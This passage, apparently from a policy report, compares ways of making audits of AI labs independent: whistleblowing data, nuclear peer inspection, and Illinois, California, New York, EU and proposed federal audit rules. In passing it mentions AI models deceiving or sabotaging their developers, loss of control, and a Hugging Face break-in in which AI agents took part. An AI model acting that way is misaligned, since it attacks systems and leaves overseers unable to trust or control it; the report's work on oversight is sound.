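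Andersen's many other clients deserted it after the scandal. In DeAngelo's theory, the prospect of losing them should have kept the firm honest. That prospect may restrain auditors even less now. Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few of them. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of just $745,000.

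### What happens when employees report problems

The hotlines that Sarbanes-Oxley required have produced a large body of data. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports, mostly from employees, at more than 1,000 American public companies. NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems, supplied the data. The data included the type of problem each report concerned and how managers handled it, but not the text of the report.

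A company with many internal reports may have many problems, or it may hear about its problems early enough to fix them. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and fewer serious lawsuits, and paid less when they were fined or sued. An earlier version of the study, from 2018, gauged the size of the effect by comparing companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the reporting system, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses it more than five in six others do.

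| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total paid in settlements |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.8% fewer | 9.1% less |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% less |

The one-year figures come from Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* and the three-year figures from SHRM's *Whistleblowers*. They don't show that the reports prevented lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage its staff to speak up and give people fewer reasons to sue. But serious misconduct should lead to both more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide some of the benefit of listening. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) says the researchers also found no link between internal reports and employees taking complaints outside the company.

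About 55% of the reports concerned matters such as harassment, discrimination and breaches of personnel policy. Only 8.1% were about workplace safety and 0.7% about accounting. The results therefore apply mainly to common problems that managers have a financial reason to act on because they could lead to a lawsuit. A manager at an AI lab has less reason to act on a warning about a danger that is lawful and would mostly affect other people.

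Even so, the study suggests how to read figures on the number of safety concerns staff raise, if labs ever publish them. A lab with very few reports might have few problems, or its employees might have given up reporting them. A rising number could be a good sign if managers were dealing with the concerns.

A reporting channel offers no protection if managers retaliate against the people who use it. *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*, by Audit Analytics, describes the case of MiMedx, an American medical company. In November 2016, two employees told company officials that MiMedx was recording sales improperly. The company denied this and sued the two employees. A long internal investigation later found misconduct, and MiMedx had to correct its accounts.

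Employees who report a problem outside the company often suffer professionally. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the federal securities regulator 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been dismissed, had left under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

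Money seems to have made employees more willing to take this risk. In healthcare, an employee who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were less available. An AI lab employee with unvested shares usually has a financial incentive to stay quiet.

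These figures are also subject to selection bias, since they would not include employees who kept silent or whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem. The two studies of staff reports are therefore compatible. Most reports may help the company with little conflict, while an employee who publicly exposes a serious fraud can lose a career.

ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reports that the benefits of a whistleblower's involvement often come after a regulator has started investigating. An investigator who knows that something went wrong at an AI lab may still need an engineer to explain which logs matter. That help can lead to a penalty only if the investigator has legal powers.

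### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

The best counterexample to Responsible Care is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded in 1979 after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants and visit each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants and shows the grades to the companies' chief executives when they meet, so the chief executive of a company with a badly run plant has to face peers who know about it.

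Joseph Rees concluded in a 1994 book that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. His evidence is a detailed case study. He could not compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did, because every American nuclear company belonged to INPO. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

INPO had several advantages that Responsible Care lacked, and AI labs lack most of them too.

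| Feature | Nuclear companies | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Staff from other plants, who know the work | Outside evaluators, on terms each lab accepts |
| Regulator | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a reactor | No American agency licenses models |
| Insurance | The industry's shared insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums | No comparable insurer |
| Cost of another company's accident | All reactor operators must contribute after a very large one | Mostly damage to the industry's reputation |
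| Competition | Limited, because the government regulated the market | Intense |
| Measures of safety | Unplanned shutdowns, radiation doses and others | No agreed measure |

King and Lenox consider the Nuclear Regulatory Commission especially important. They cite Rees's description of it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which could punish companies that took advantage of the system. They report that INPO twice chose to give the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. A chief executive who ignored criticism from the rest of the industry therefore risked losing the income from a reactor. The chemical association had no similar authority backing its code, and antitrust rules limited the penalties it could impose.

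Because a poor grade could raise a plant's yearly insurance premium, companies had a reason to improve even when a shutdown was unlikely. Industry inspection was linked to insurance long before this. Koivula and Tlaie write that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection companies. Koivula and Tlaie would like insurers to offer lower premiums to AI companies that pass credible assessments, but acknowledge that this is difficult because AI could cause harm across many countries at once. They argue that strong liability laws would be necessary. An insurer has little reason to reward safety if the lab would not have to pay for the damage.

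Peer inspection also worked because nuclear companies ran similar plants and rarely competed for the same customers, so they lost little by sharing better ways to train operators. An Anthropic engineer who inspected an OpenAI training run, however, would learn things that could help Anthropic build a better model. The labs would probably have to use inspectors from neutral organisations, who would have fewer rivalries with the labs but might know less about how a lab runs its largest projects.

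INPO keeps its grades from the public, so it would still fail one of the tests for a check on a lab. The secrecy may encourage companies to be honest with their inspectors, and it does less harm when a regulator can carry out its own inspections. If AI labs copied the secrecy without having such a regulator, outsiders would have to trust the labs to discipline each other.

METR came close to one part of this system in 2026, when it gave four labs private reports. It could go further by grading the labs and showing all the grades to their chief executives. That might embarrass the worst performer into improving, but the lab could ignore its grade without risking a shutdown or a higher insurance bill.

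## Laws and funding schemes meant to make audits independent

A lab can ignore a bad grade from a private inspector more easily than it could skip an audit required by law and enforced by an attorney general. Legislators in American states, Congress and the EU have begun to write rules for outside checks on AI companies, though few are in force yet. Researchers have also proposed other ways to choose and pay auditors.

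### The laws compared

California and New York make the largest AI developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither state requires an outside audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Two California laws signed on 9 September set rules for auditors without requiring anyone to hire one.

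Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three states use nearly the same definitions. The main duties in their laws apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Who must have an outside check | Who picks and pays | Ties it bars | What the public sees | Penalty | Status |
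|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody | No rule | None | Safety framework and reports on new models | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No rule | None | Safety framework and reports on new models | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year | The lab | A financial interest in each other; pay that depends on the result | Summary and redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; audits from January 2028 |
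| California SB 813 | Nobody | The company, if it wants a check | Operational or management dependence; pay that depends on the result | The state's criteria for verifiers | A verifier can lose its state designation | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | No rule | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; some past and future jobs | A register of auditors | Removal from the register | Signed; register due by January 2029 |
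| EU Code of Practice | Labs that sign it, for their riskiest models, with exceptions | The lab picks | Dependence on the lab | Summaries, where these help to manage the risk | For breaking the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Voluntary; the EU can fine labs under the Act since August 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Large developers, every year; the largest also need a licensed verifier | The lab picks and may pay its auditor | A financial interest in each other | Safety framework and reasons for changing it | A verifier can lose its licence | Proposed; in committee |

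Members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### What an Illinois auditor will check

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor must determine whether the lab has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. A framework must cover ten subjects, including security, internal use and the point at which a model becomes dangerous, but the lab decides what to promise on each.

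A lab can therefore pass an audit by promising little. If OpenAI used its *Frontier Governance Framework* in Illinois, for instance, its auditor could report full compliance even if the company kept developing a model past the "Critical" level.

The auditor should have better access than most evaluators have had, because it can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. But the lab can make the auditor work on its premises and can limit copying and note-taking. In its report, the auditor must describe its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest among its staff.

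The lab then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and must explain them as far as it safely can. It sends the same redacted copy to the state. The attorney general is responsible for enforcing the law but has no express right under it to the full text, and so may know no more about the audit than the public does.

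The fines are small. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. If its auditor reports a serious breach, a large lab will probably worry more about the press coverage than the fine.

Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but its definition would miss some of the failures that have caused the most concern. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met another part of the definition, such as the one covering a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count any loss of control.

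### Rules for auditors in California and Europe

California's SB 813 requires a state agency to decide what makes a good "independent verification organisation", a body with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says that no developer has to hire one.

An early draft gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. If someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the drafts, shows that legislators removed this presumption. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence but needn't accept it as proof. A lenient certificate will therefore protect a careless lab less, but labs that are careful also have less reason to pay for a demanding audit.

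AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. From 2029, auditors must join a public register before auditing the systems a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. Their reports must state what they could not examine and any important gaps in their access. This information would be useful to the public, but auditors give their reports to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require the client to publish them. The state expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the scheme, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

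Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards compulsory audits. If California later requires such audits, it will at least have a register and some standards ready.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, which explains why accounts of the European rules differ. Koivula and Tlaie write that the Code requires independent assessments in certain situations, while NPR reports that EU law only recommends them. A lab that signs the Code agrees to bring in independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risk. The lab can skip them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if the lab has searched and found nobody qualified. With so few evaluators available, labs might use the second exception often.

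A lab that doesn't sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must show the European Commission in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### An alleged breach of SB 53

California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The first public accusation under the law came in February 2026, soon after it took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging the company, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

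OpenAI replied that it had followed its framework but that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The state has since sued OpenAI over incidents that include the Hugging Face break-in. That lawsuit is a much larger case and may show how courts treat a lab's safety promises.

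An Illinois auditor facing the same dispute would have to decide what an ambiguous promise meant while being paid by the lab that wrote it. Moore and colleagues found that professional auditors leaned towards a client's view on such questions.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has tried compulsory audits of another kind of AI, with disappointing results. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that screen job applicants with software to have an independent auditor check the software every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must post the results online and tell applicants that it uses the software. City rules bar auditors who helped develop the software or have a financial interest in the employer or the seller, but a company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

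For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city interprets this narrowly. An employer whose recruiters consider the software's score alongside other factors can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. An employer that posts no audit may have no such software, may have software that the law doesn't cover, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell which explanation is right.

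The published audits may not be typical either. They report an impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 0.9. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published ratios were above that. The software may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have avoided publishing it by no longer using the software or deciding that the law didn't apply.

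The city mostly waited for complaints, although applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know is being used. When its enforcement agency checked 32 companies, it found one that appeared to break the law. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that his auditors had looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

The Illinois law should avoid the worst of this problem. It covers a handful of large companies, defined by their revenue and the computing used to train their models, and the state will publish a list of those that have registered. Reporters would soon notice if OpenAI posted no audit. A company near the computing threshold could still keep quiet, because labs rarely disclose how much computing they used. The law also gives labs plenty of discretion over what they promise in their frameworks and what they redact, so readers could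 still learn very little from a published audit.

### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

Some reformers want private bodies to do more than check compliance. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments lack the specialist knowledge to write good rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to voters. Under their proposal, the government would decide what outcomes it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better methods. Anthropic would be one of their customers, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but not to reject it.

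Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promoted a similar idea. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of that bill. Freedman argues that independent verifiers could keep technical facts separate from political decisions about what to force companies to do. In Fathom's version, developers would volunteer for verification and get partial protection from lawsuits in return.

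Scholl thinks the competition would make verifiers worse. A lab wants a quick, cheap certificate, so a verifier that demands more than the government's minimum would lose business to one that doesn't. Someone buying an AI service may also prefer one with fewer restrictions, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, whereas someone buying a building usually wants a strict fire inspection because they could die in a fire.

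He also points out that Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator impose real penalties, whereas Fathom's verifier could only stop certifying the lab, and would lose its own income by doing so. He doubts that verifiers would protect facts from politics, since vaccines remain politically divisive despite good evidence that they are safe.

The FRONTIER Act contains a partial answer. It would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. The verifier could keep its licence if it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the lab failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to put their warnings in writing.

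The threat of losing a licence deters lenient verifiers only if failures come to light often enough. Suppose leniency earns a verifier an extra $20 million a year, and each year there is a 2% chance that a disaster exposes it and costs it a licence worth $300 million. Its expected loss is $6 million a year, so leniency is still profitable. The numbers are invented, but the example fits Scholl's point that credit rating agencies profited for years before the 2008 crisis showed how bad their ratings were. A regulator could make detection more likely by reviewing verifiers' work between disasters, for example by checking whether they had noticed faults that later caused minor incidents.

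The act's standard would also be hard to apply. Under it, protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and a lab could choose the verifier whose method favoured it.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop labs from shopping around, but Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods. That seems too pessimistic, because a regulator could give more assignments to the verifiers with the best record of finding faults, who would then compete for its approval instead of the lab's. Mayhew and colleagues found that choosing auditors this way improved audits in laboratory experiments, though a regulator would still need an agreed way to measure verifiers' accuracy in AI.

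### What each remedy would change

| Remedy | Dependence it reduces | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund or levy | On the lab's fee and choice of auditor | On the lab for access; on its goodwill too, if payments are voluntary |
| Random assignment | On pleasing the lab to win the next job | On the lab for access, and for the fee unless someone else pays |
| Ban on other business | On sales to or alongside the lab | On the audit fee; on donors or investors with a stake in the lab |
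| Waiting periods | On a past or future job at the lab | On fees and access |
| Higher assurance levels | On the lab's own account of what it does | On whoever chooses and pays the auditor |
| Government evaluators | On fees and private donors | On ministers; on the lab for access, unless a law compels it |

Koivula and Tlaie have proposed the most detailed pooled fund. Each leading lab would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate each contribution at $10 million to $50 million a year, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, much like the arrangement in Gujarat. It would also move assessors to a different lab after a set period.

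The labs' own Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, which would depend on voluntary contributions, so a lab that disliked its assessments could stop paying. Illinois has a stronger mechanism because it will require each large developer to pay a share of the cost of running the state's AI law. Legislators could use a similar charge to fund the audits.

A fund would also need to cover computing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article republished on his website. The investigators spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The smallest contribution Koivula and Tlaie suggest would have covered that amount 25 times. But money alone would not have given METR a different model that was equally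 good at reading the agents' messages.

A regulator could make random assignment work with specialist evaluators by drawing from a separate list for each subject. If a list had only two or three names, the lab would soon know all the evaluators on it, and they might still want to stay on good terms with the lab.

The scope of a ban on other business between labs and their auditors depends heavily on its wording. The Illinois law forbids a lab and its auditor from having a "financial interest" in each other. That clearly covers shares, but it may not cover Accenture's business helping companies use Claude. It also seems not to cover shared backers, such as Sequoia, which has invested in both Irregular and OpenAI, because neither company owns part of the other.

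AB 1405 is broader. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it forbids an audit if the auditor has any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Under that rule, Anthropic would find it much harder to defend hiring Accenture as its auditor. Licensed accounting firms can follow their profession's own independence rules instead, and the state's accountancy board would investigate complaints about them. Those rules have been in use longer, but they weren't designed for firms that also sell AI consulting.

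California's legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the labs they audit. Earlier drafts banned such moves for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the lab only while they are working on the audit, so they could join it the day after finishing. People who had an important role in the work under examination must still wait 12 months after leaving the lab before they can audit it. The hope of a future job is more likely than a past job to make an auditor lenient, so legislators kept the 12-month wait where it is less useful. They may have worried that a longer ban on future jobs would deter scarce specialists.

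*Frontier AI Auditing* deals with a different problem, which is how much an auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely a good deal on what the company tells them. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers, and the second, which involves more access to private information, as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Stating an audit's level would help readers judge how much it could have found, but a lab could still choose a sympathetic auditor at any level.

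Government evaluators don't depend on fees from labs. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, so it would keep its income even if a lab stopped cooperating. But labs give it access voluntarily, and no British law requires them to hand over an unreleased model.

The institute also belongs to a government that wants the labs' technology and investment. In February 2025 Britain agreed with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services, and it made a similar agreement with OpenAI that July. Ministers might not welcome a damaging report on a company they hope will invest in the country. A government's priorities can also change with an election. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute's American counterpart, dropping the word "safety", and told it to help American companies avoid burdensome regulation abroad.

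A law could at least settle how much access outside evaluators get. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that legislators should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The Illinois law does neither. It gives auditors a right to the material they need to check compliance, but it doesn't require labs to let anyone test their models. A lab could give SecureBio four days with its next model, or no time at all, and still pass its audit.
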